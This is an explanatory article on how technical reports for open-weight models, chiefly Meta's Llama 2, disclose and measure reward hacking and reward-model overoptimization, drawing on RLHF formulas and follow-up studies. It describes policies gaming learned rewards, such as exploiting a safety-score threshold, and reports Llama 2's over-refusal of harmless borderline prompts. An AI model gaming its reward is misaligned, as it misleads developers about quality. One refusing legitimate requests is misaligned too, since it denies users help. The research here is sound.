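# What open-weight model reports disclose about reward hacking

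## Reward models, and what a technical report can show about their exploitation

An open-weight language model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to text. Anyone with enough hardware can download the model, run it and train it further. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron. Developers of open-weight models may withhold the training data, the code and the intermediate versions, but some release those too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of the reasoning model Olmo 3 Think, whose developers published data and checkpoints (saved states of the model during training) from every stage.

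For most open-weight models, the main account of training is the technical report the developer publishes with the parameters. Some of these reports mention reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting flaws in it while its responses get no better or get worse. How much such a mention establishes depends on where the reward comes from and what the developer can measure.

### From demonstrations to a learned reward

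Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts a network to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's example is the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B, which completed a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name, then continued with text about senators, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

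Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is still trained to predict the next word, but on examples of good responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using about 40 contractors and about 13,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard starting point.

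People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an excellent one. Developers therefore collect preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which the judge preferred. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time, so a single ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The pairs train a reward model, typically a copy of a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Its ranking loss for one pair is

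−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, and r the score that the reward model gives. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and σ of the score difference is the probability that the reward model assigns to the choice the judge actually made. If the two scores are equal, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

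The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the result. A reward score has no natural zero, and a rising reward curve in a report carries little information about quality by itself.

Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6 percent. This is close to the rate at which one person predicts another, and part of the remaining 30 percent is ordinary human disagreement. But the figure is an average over the kind of responses the contractors saw, so it does not measure accuracy on responses that nobody has yet produced.

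### Training against the preferences

From here on, "the policy" means the language model being trained, which produces responses that are then scored. Developers have several ways to push its responses toward higher scores, and three recur in the reports.

Rejection sampling is the simplest. The developer draws K responses to each prompt, y₁ to y_K, keeps

the yₖ with the highest r(x, yₖ), for k = 1, …, K

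and fine-tunes the policy on the winners as if they were human demonstrations. Lambert calls it "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in preference training, and puts K at 10 to 30 or more in successful uses. Without the fine-tuning step, when the developer simply serves the winner to the user, the procedure goes by the name of best-of-n sampling.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm updates the policy in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity it maximizes is

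E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started as (normally a supervised fine-tuned model), and E is the average over prompts x and over responses y that the policy generates. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves away from π₀. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its weight. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports PPO runs with β = 0.05. At that weight, a response that is 1,000 times as likely under the policy as under π₀ loses about 0.35 points of reward.

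Ouyang and colleagues say the penalty is meant to reduce overoptimization, which is training on a reward to the point where the quality it stands for, or performance on other tasks, falls. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

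The method that Rafailov and colleagues themselves propose, direct preference optimization or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. They start from the PPO objective above. Its exact solution is a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Turning this around expresses the reward through the policy: r(x, y) equals β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In the ranking loss that extra term cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

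−log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

Training lowers the loss by increasing the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's, compared with the starting model. This ratio can rise even if the preferred response becomes less likely. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities tend to fall, the rejected one further, and that the effect on everything outside the training pairs is poorly understood.

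Many recent developers add a stage with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the response, for example against a known answer.

### Why optimization finds the errors

Suppose that a reward model scores 99 percent of a policy's responses sensibly but overrates the other 1 percent so badly that they outscore any sound response. If a developer draws K responses independently and trains on the highest-scoring one, the chance that it is an overrated response is 1 − 0.99^K. That is about 10 percent at K = 10, 26 percent at K = 30 and 63 percent at K = 100. At K = 30, an error that affected 1 percent of the policy's output therefore affects about a quarter of its new training data.

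The effect compounds over repeated rounds of selection and fine-tuning. If fine-tuning on that data raised the share of overrated responses from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100, a second pass at K = 30 would select an overrated response for 79 percent of prompts. Underrating a good response does far less harm, since that response mostly loses to another good one. PPO has the same effect without drawing sets of responses. It makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the policy generates them more often and the algorithm rewards them again.

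Random noise in the scores would be a milder problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyzes the case where the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then raises true quality by the rise in score multiplied by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, half of the rise in score is real improvement. Under these assumptions, more optimization wastes effort but never makes the responses worse.

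Quality falls only if the reward model errs systematically on responses unlike those in its training data. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better among the labeled pairs, the reward model learns to favor length, and the policy then produces answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes the fragility of reward models mainly to poor generalization beyond their training distribution. It lists remedies that researchers have tried, including rewards that control for length and ensembles of reward models.

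Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting, but they are different faults. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy earns high reward on new prompts too. In Lambert's words, the metric itself "was never quite right".

### An experiment with a known answer

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of the responses throughout training, and collecting enough human labels for that would be expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT work as the "gold" standard, treating its scores as correct by definition. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers held back 10 percent for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a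 policy against a proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, while also recording the gold score.

The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score carried on upward. The researchers plotted it against d, the square root of KL(π ‖ π₀), which serves as a measure of how far the policy has moved. Two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d (a − b·d)

PPO: gold score = d (a − b·log d)

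The constants a and b depend on the proxy reward model. Roughly, a governs the early gain and b governs the later damage. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. They acknowledge that the PPO formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked higher. More preference data also helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. The larger of the two policies tested gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more.

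One prompt from the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the winning response was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, a sentence about a tornado won, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, a response about potholes scored well on both. Single prompts are noisy, and the clean curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

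In this experiment, the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from its starting point but didn't measurably improve the gold score at that distance, so it acted much like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to their settings, and Lambert's textbook says instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, runs with larger, 70-billion-parameter reward models did better with the penalty coefficient β lowered to 0.0325, which fits the idea that better reward models are harder to exploit.

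As a remedy, many developers train in rounds and collect fresh preferences on the latest policy each time. The fitted curve can also be used to estimate how much this helps. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds, each with a new reward model, the PPO formula predicts a gold score b·d·log k higher than with a single round. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that a and b stay the same from round to round, and they did not test it.

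Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the PPO curve to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The curve fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic alternative. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

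The experiment uses a gold model as a stand-in for human judgment, so it cannot detect where the model's labels differ from what people actually want. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation.

### What a developer can disclose

A company training a real model has no gold reward to plot, because its true standard is human judgment, which it can collect at a few checkpoints at most. Some substitutes need fewer human judgments. Lambert describes one from a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues, who split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized the policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. The check is informative but lenient, because two reward models trained on the same kind of data are likely to share some errors, and a policy that exploits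 a shared error will score well on both.

Technical reports offer evidence of three strengths about reward hacking. The weakest is a general statement that the problem exists or that some step guards against it, such as the InstructGPT paper's remark about the KL penalty, or a sentence in Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 about reward models losing accuracy as the chat model changes. Such a statement is decent evidence that the developer took the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how large the problem was or whether the step worked.

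A measurement quantifies something relevant, such as the accuracy of an old reward model on a new policy's responses, or the share of responses that exploit a known flaw. It can show that a problem existed in that training run but cannot, on its own, show what caused the problem or what would have reduced it.

To show that a remedy specifically reduces reward model exploitation, a developer needs a controlled comparison of two or more training runs that differ in one respect and are measured the same way. The KL penalty shows why this matters. Ouyang and colleagues added it to mitigate overoptimization, and a reader of their statement alone would reasonably take it to be a specific remedy. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and held everything else fixed, it did limit the damage, but no better than stopping training earlier would have.

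If a report doesn't mention reward hacking, that is very weak evidence of whether it occurred, because no rule requires developers to report it. Researchers can use the published parameters to test the model for habits left over from reward hacking, such as padding its answers, but they have only the version the developer chose to release. Without the reward model, the preference data and the rejected checkpoints, they cannot reconstruct the training curve that led to that version.

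## Llama 2 (2023): reward models retrained as the chat model changed

In 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of pretrained models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, along with dialogue versions called Llama 2-Chat. According to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the team first fine-tuned the pretrained models on 27,540 examples of good responses. It then trained five successive chat versions against reward models, using rejection sampling at first and adding PPO later. Meanwhile, annotators kept labeling new preference pairs, and the team kept retraining the reward models on them.

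The Llama 2 paper explains that as Llama 2-Chat improved, its responses became different from the ones the reward models had learned from. Reward model accuracy, according to the paper, "can quickly degrade if not exposed to this new sample distribution". Meta therefore collected preferences on responses from the latest chat models before training the next version.

### Fourteen weeks of comparisons

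Annotators wrote a prompt and compared two responses from different variants of the model, sampled at varying temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is). They picked the response they preferred and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta ran separate tracks for helpfulness and safety, each with its own guidelines. On the safety track, annotators also marked which responses were safe. Meta left out any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. In the remaining pairs, only the preferred response was safe in 18 percent, both were safe in 47 percent, and neither was in 35 percent.

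New comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. The total was 1,418,091, and more than half came from the last four batches. The average response grew from 159 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 259. Prompts also became harder, because the team asked annotators to start with simple requests and work up to complex ones.

A simple way to demonstrate the decay would be to freeze a reward model trained on the early batches and measure its accuracy on pairs from later chat models. Meta had the data to do this because it held back 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing. But neither the fine-tuning chapter nor its appendix contains this measurement. Touvron and colleagues give accuracy only for the held-back comparisons pooled together. For the decay itself, they cite a 2020 paper by Thomas Scialom and colleagues. Scialom is also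 the last author of the Llama 2 report.

The Llama 2 paper plots the accuracy of reward models of several sizes as the weekly comparison data accumulate. Accuracy rises with both data and model size and had not leveled off by the end. But each week added newer comparisons as well as more of them, so the curves can't separate the benefit of fresh data from the benefit of more data.

### What the accuracy figures measure

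The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each final reward model ranked the same way as the annotator; random guessing would score about 50%.

| Reward model | Test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Safety | Safety | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
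| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |

Both models do well when the annotator had a clear preference and only slightly better than chance on near-ties. The overall figures are close to the bottom of each range, so weak preferences must make up much of the test data. For comparison, GPT-4, when simply asked to choose the better answer, scored 58.6 percent on the helpfulness pairs and 58.1 percent on the safety pairs. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. That is plausible, since a wrong choice between two nearly equal responses does little harm, but they do not test it.

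Over the 14 weeks, the share of near-ties in new batches rose sharply and the share of clear preferences fell, because a better chat model more often produces two good responses. Since the reward model is less accurate on near-ties, its average accuracy on new batches could fall even if it judged the new responses as well as the old ones. For example, if the helpfulness model's accuracy at each rating stayed the same, its average would be 66 percent with the four ratings equally common, but 62 percent with a mix of 10 percent significantly better, 20 percent better, 30 percent slightly better and 40 percent near-ties. A convincing test of decay would have to compare old and new pairs with the same rating.

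### The margin loss and the open-source data

The team changed the standard ranking loss to make use of the four-point rating. The new loss for one pair is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m )

where m is a margin that grows with the strength of the preference. They tried a small version, with margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 from the strongest rating to the weakest, and a large one with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose a reward model scores the preferred response 1 point above the rejected one, and the annotator called it significantly better. Without a margin the loss is 0.31. With the small margin it is 0.69, and with the large margin 2.13, so training pushes much harder to widen the gap.

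The gain in this controlled comparison was modest. On the helpfulness test, average accuracy was 62.5 percent without a margin, 63.0 percent with the small one and 62.9 percent with the large one. With the large margin, accuracy on clear preferences rose from 79.1 to 80.7 percent, while accuracy on near-ties fell from 54.5 to 54.3 percent. The margin also pushed scores toward two extremes, and the large margin did so more strongly. Touvron and colleagues note that PPO can be sensitive to such shifts in the reward distribution and suggest work on calibration. They measured the effect on the reward model, so the comparison doesn't show whether adding a margin increased or decreased the chat model's exploitation of the reward.

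The safety reward model has a further loss term that trains it to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. The term raised average accuracy from 63.7 to 64.5 percent. It had a larger effect on recall, the share of unsafe responses that the model caught, which rose from 73.0 to 90.4 percent at a cutoff score of 0.5.

Only about half of the available comparisons were Meta's own. The other 1.5 million or so came from seven public datasets, including preference data from Anthropic and OpenAI and a large collection from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The team first used the public data to get the reward models started while it collected its own annotations. It then reconsidered using this data, since the reward model was meant to learn preferences about Llama 2-Chat's responses, not those of models in general. The team kept the data because it saw no harm to accuracy and because the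 data "could enable better generalization for the reward model and prevent reward hacking".

The Llama 2 paper tentatively suggests that including public preference data in reward model training could help prevent reward hacking, one of the few places where it connects a specific choice to the problem. The reasoning makes sense, since a reward model with broader training might score unfamiliar responses more sensibly. Testing the idea would have required training two chat models, one against a reward model trained with the public data and one against a reward model trained without it, but the paper reports no such comparison. It gives the final data mixtures without figures for the alternatives. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts of Meta's safety data and the public datasets. The safety model was trained on Meta's safety data and Anthropic's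 harmlessness data, with 10 percent helpfulness data mixed in.

### Two reward models and the rule that combines them

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two can conflict. The appendix gives two examples. A response explaining how the organizers of a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A response declining to help a user sell customers cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

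PPO needs one number per response, so the team wrote a rule to choose between the scores. They had tagged the prompts in their dataset that might draw out unsafe responses. The rule is:

- If the prompt has the tag, or if the safety score is below 0.15, the reward is the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

Applied to the two examples, the rule gives:

| Response | Reward if the prompt has the tag | Reward if it does not |
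|---|---|---|
| Explains how to set up a Ponzi scheme | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Declines to help sell cars that don't run | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The safety score of the Ponzi explanation is low but above 0.15, so without a tag the rule does not use that score and the response earns nearly the maximum reward.

The team then converts the score s to log( s / (1 − s) ), which spreads out values near 0 and 1. For example, 0.98 becomes 3.89, 0.95 becomes 2.94, 0.21 becomes −1.32 and 0.20 becomes −1.39. Finally, they "whiten" the results, shifting and rescaling them to a standard mean and spread, for stability and to keep the reward in proportion to the KL penalty. Without rescaling, the same penalty would have less effect with a reward model that gives more extreme scores.

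On Meta's safety test data, 89 percent of the responses that scored below the 0.15 cutoff were unsafe (a precision of 0.89), but 45 percent of all unsafe responses scored above it (a recall of 0.55). Those responses still receive their safety score if the prompt is tagged, but otherwise they are rewarded for helpfulness alone, so the rule depends heavily on the tags. Precision would probably be lower on ordinary prompts, where unsafe responses are rarer.

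The rule also makes the reward jump at the safety threshold, which a policy could in principle exploit. Suppose a response to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.98. If its safety score is 0.14, the reward after the logit is −1.82. If its safety score is 0.16, the reward is 3.89. A tiny change in wording could therefore raise the reward a great deal. Touvron and colleagues describe no such behavior, and the KL penalty discourages it to some extent.

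The Llama 2 paper argues that a single reward model trained on both helpfulness and safety would have to pick the better response and also recognize adversarial prompts, and that separate models make the task easier. Neither the chapter on reward modeling nor the appendix on the conflict between the two goals includes a comparison with a joint model. The closest evidence is the accuracy table above. On helpfulness pairs, the safety model scored 7 points below the helpfulness model. But the helpfulness model, which was trained on some safety comparisons and so was already partly a joint model, came within 1.7 points of the safety model on safety pairs. On accuracy alone, the case for a separate safety model is weak. Separate models do have a practical advantage, since developers can choose which score to use for each prompt.

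### Simulations of repeated retraining

Meta did not publish the reward models or the weekly comparisons, so outsiders can't run the missing test on Llama 2 itself, but they can simulate the procedure. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi did this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using the gold-model design that Gao and colleagues introduced. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a policy against a reward model learned from human preferences.) A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human annotators. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs.

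In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy and ran PPO against it for 6,000 steps, checking the gold score on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps. In most cases they used eight random seeds.

In the first round, the proxy reward model was trained only on responses from the supervised starting model. The gold score collapsed once the KL divergence from that model passed about 200, and it fell below zero. Responses had at most 256 tokens, so this is a very large shift of at least 0.8 per token. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at large KL divergences, however the reward model's training data was chosen.

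The simulation can separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data, which Meta's curves cannot. In one arrangement, the researchers trained each proxy only on the newest 1,000 comparisons and restarted the policy from the same supervised model every round. The fourth proxy then had as much data as the first, but its data came from a policy that had already been optimized. This prevented the collapse, though the researchers ran this arrangement with only four seeds. Keeping all the comparisons from every round worked better still, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Drawing a fixed-size sample from all the rounds worked slightly better than using only the newest data, but worse than keeping everything.

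Wolf and colleagues also tried a more direct measure of how far the proxy and gold models diverge. They put both models' scores on a common scale and compared the distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is near zero when two distributions match. The discrepancy shrank as the policy came to resemble the one that had produced the proxy's training pairs, then rose as the policy moved further away, with the fastest rise in the first round. This is the closest the study comes to observing the decay that Meta asserted, but it is still indirect because two reward models can have identical score distributions and rank individual responses differently.

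Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was the most robust choice. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy instead, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement but did not recover the runs that had gone badly wrong. Averaging the scores of successive reward models did no better than using the newest one, at least with the smaller proxies.

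Meta's procedure matches the two choices that performed best. Its final helpfulness reward model was trained on all the helpfulness comparisons, and Touvron and colleagues briefly mention that each new version of the chat model started again from the base model.

Gains in the simulation flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four in every arrangement. Gao and colleagues' estimate that the benefit of k rounds grows with log k flattens similarly, with the second round adding 0.69 units and the fourth 0.29. The simulation doesn't test their formula, since they assumed that the policy continues from round to round.

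These results may not fully apply to Llama 2. The simulated policy was much smaller, and the gold model labeled pairs with perfect consistency, unlike people. The simulation's KL penalty had a weight of 0.0001, compared with 0.005 or 0.01 in Meta's PPO runs. Reward scales differ, so the weights aren't strictly comparable, but Llama 2-Chat probably stayed much closer to its starting point. The simulation is good evidence that retraining on fresh comparisons prevents severe overoptimization, but weaker evidence of how much Meta gained from weekly batches under milder optimization.

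Researchers at Meta later reported a related result with a different kind of reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it scores a response. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained the main version on responses from the policy they intended to improve, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. They drew 16 responses to each mathematical problem, and a stronger model labeled them right or wrong, which produced 18,774 training examples for a judge with 32 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained judges on other models' responses. They found that the matched judge improved the policy more and that the mismatched judges "struggle to provide accurate signals". Because they compared different models rather than earlier and later versions of the same one, the result supports Meta's reasoning but doesn't measure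 how quickly a reward model becomes outdated.

### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

Meta tracked reward model accuracy because it considered accuracy one of the most important proxies for the quality of Llama 2-Chat. The team wrote that, other things being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the chat model. Several later studies varied the reward model and measured the effect on the policy.

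Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran the test closest to real use. They used each of nine well-regarded reward models to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts and used each reward model's highest-scoring response as the preferred one in a pair for DPO. They then collected 12,190 votes on the nine resulting models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer.

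The choice of reward model affected the trained model's Arena score. The nine trained models ranged from 1172 to 1216, and four scored slightly below the untrained model, which scored 1178 with a margin of error of about 10 points. Of the measures that Frick and colleagues compared, a reward model's accuracy on human preference pairs was the best single predictor of its trained model's score, and their evaluations reached a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena scores. For RewardBench, the main earlier benchmark for reward models, the correlation among top models was negative. In most cases, a reward model's results on its weaker categories of prompt predicted the outcome better than its average did. Frick and colleagues suggest that the policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training, which fits the view of reward hacking as a search for errors. The results are rough because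 they come from nine reward models, one base model and one training method. Frick and colleagues also warn that PPO, which is more prone to overoptimization, might behave differently.

Other experiments found a looser connection. In a synthetic setting, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found a weak positive correlation between reward model accuracy and the quality of the trained policy. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *It Takes Two* (2024) tested ten reward models and ten policies, all built on Llama 2 7B, and varied their quality through the amount of training data. On questions from StackExchange, better reward models generally gave better results up to a point, after which further improvement made no difference. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced better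 language models than the most accurate ones did. Those experiments used reward models for narrow qualities such as relevance and factuality, and judged the results with separate, highly accurate models.

Part of the explanation is that accuracy measures only whether the reward model ranks a pair correctly and ignores the size of the score gap, while PPO trains on the scores themselves.

Aggarwal and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on math problems whose answers are complex expressions, with rewards based on checking each response against a known answer. They compared three checkers: a rule-based program, a small fine-tuned model, and a large general-purpose model. They also tested the checkers against human labels on 168 difficult cases, chosen because the rule-based program and a strong language model had disagreed about them. The small model agreed with the human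 labels 83 percent of the time and the large model 95 percent, while the rule-based program failed on nearly all of the cases. The Qwen model's average benchmark score was 13.3 before training. It rose to 31.8 with the large model as checker and to 16.3 with the rule-based program, but fell to 9.5 with the small model. On a dataset with mostly numerical answers, all three checkers produced scores between 28.7 and 30.5, so a checker that is harmful for one kind of training data can be good enough for another.

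For Llama 2, large differences in reward model accuracy are therefore a reasonable guide to the quality of the resulting policy, but small ones are a poor guide. In an experiment by Frick and colleagues, the reward model behind the best result was 2 points more accurate on human preferences than its smaller version (66.6 against 64.6 percent), yet the policies trained with the two were statistically indistinguishable. Meta's margin loss improved reward model accuracy by only half a point.

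## Llama 2 (2023): how versions were chosen and checked against human ratings

Meta used its reward models both to train Llama 2-Chat and to decide which trained model to keep. A policy that had learned to exploit a flaw in the reward models could therefore benefit in both training and selection. How likely this was depends on how the team trained each version and how often people judged the results.

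### Five versions

Touvron and colleagues called their successive models RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. They report using only rejection sampling up to V4, then running PPO on top of the rejection-sampled model before sampling again.

The team ran rejection sampling only on the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected responses. If the reward model overrated some of those responses, the smaller models were trained on them too. Touvron and colleagues do not report the K they used, the number of responses sampled per prompt, but they plot reward for up to 100 samples. The maximum reward rises with more samples while the median stays flat, and they interpret the difference as the potential gain from rejection sampling. That is true only if the reward model scores the top responses accurately. Overrated responses are also more likely to be selected as K grows, which would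 widen the gap in the same way.

At first, the team chose each version's training responses only from the preceding version's samples, so V3 learned only from V2's. The models kept improving overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing poems that rhyme. The team found this by examining responses, not from a score. For later versions, it added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. Touvron and colleagues write that this improved performance considerably and fixed the problem, but give no figures.

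The Llama 2 paper describes V3's trouble with rhyming as forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it trains on new data. That account doesn't quite fit, because each version started again from the base model, so V3 had no skills from V2 to overwrite. It learned only from the selected samples. The reward model may have contributed. If it gave little weight to rhyme, selection would not have favored poems that rhymed, and the skill could have faded from one round to the next, which would count as overoptimization. Adding older samples would help in either case, so that fix doesn't show which explanation is right. The team could have checked the reward model by scoring pairs of poems that differed only in whether they rhymed.

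Adding PPO made it harder for the reward model to score responses accurately. In rejection sampling, all the responses in a round come from one fixed model, whose responses annotators may already have compared. In PPO, each batch comes from the policy as updated by the previous step, so by the end of a run the reward model is scoring responses from a policy whose outputs no annotator has seen. Touvron and colleagues point out that repeated rounds reduce the difference between the two methods in practice.

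### The KL penalty and early stopping

The Llama 2 team set the weight of the KL penalty, β, to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models. They found that the penalty helped keep training stable and reduce reward hacking. They do not explain why β was smaller for the larger models, and they do not compare runs with different values.

These weights penalize drift from the starting model only lightly. The team had rescaled the reward to a standard spread. If that means a standard deviation of 1, then at β = 0.005 a response that is 1,000 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model loses only 0.03 standard deviations of reward. A 250-token response would lose a full standard deviation only if each token were, on average, more than twice as likely as under the starting model.

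The penalty may also have missed some of the drift, because it measures distance from the model that PPO started with. If that was the rejection-sampled model, as the order of training suggests, the penalty did not include any drift that rejection sampling had already caused.

Other work casts doubt on the penalty as a specific remedy. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like early stopping and set it to zero in their other PPO runs. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits how much harm a flawed reward can do but leaves the reward flawed. This criticism supports the paper's own proposal, which is to correct the reward instead, but it is sound. The paper also notes that some recent large-scale training leaves the penalty out, citing a 2025 project that removed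 it when training models to produce long chains of reasoning. Programs can often check the answers in that kind of training, so the penalty matters less there than with a learned reward.

PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each, or about 100,000 to 200,000 responses in total. An iteration on the 70B model took about 330 seconds, so a full run lasted between 18 and 37 hours. The team used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

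Touvron and colleagues do not say who or what judged the responses to those held-out prompts. If the reward model judged them, the procedure could detect overfitting but not reward hacking. A human judge or an independent model could have detected both.

### Selection by reward, then by people

At each stage from V1 to V5, the team trained several candidates in different ways. It first compared them by how much their scores from the latest reward models improved, which saved money and time. Human evaluators later rated only the major versions.

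*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that a fixed reward model's own score almost always rises under optimization, so a candidate that is already overoptimized can still look like the best one when a team selects by reward. Selection also favors candidates whose scores the reward model's errors have inflated. If five candidates were equally good and their scores differed only because of normally distributed errors in the reward model, the highest score would be, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

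Comparing candidates with the latest reward models reduces this problem if those models are newer than the ones used to train the candidates, since a newer model may have learned from responses that exposed an older one's mistakes. Touvron and colleagues used the best reward model available at the time for rejection sampling, but they do not make clear how often they also used it to compare the candidates.

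Thomas Scialom described the same order of work in an interview on the Super Data Science Podcast, *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023), with automatic evaluation followed by detailed human evaluation and red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad responses. The later stages could affect a release. Meta trained a 34B chat model but did not publish it with the others because, according to Touvron and colleagues, the team lacked time to red-team it sufficiently. The interviewer suggested that the model had fallen short on safety, and Scialom agreed that this was one of the main reasons. He added that the team had not had time to find out whether the cause was poor fine-tuning or an error in the evaluation.

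Users also noticed a change that did not show up in the average reward scores. The team trained six variants of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus between 0 and 100 percent of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level, but users found that the models trained on more safety data answered some questions more cautiously. The team then trained a classifier to detect refusals of legitimate requests and found that these refusals increased with the amount of safety data.

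The model wrongly refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary helpfulness prompts, far too few to noticeably affect an average. The refusal rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts that sounded dangerous but weren't, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. Scialom recalled that "too safe" was one of the two main complaints after the release. Touvron and colleagues treat these refusals as a side effect of safety tuning, not as reward hacking.

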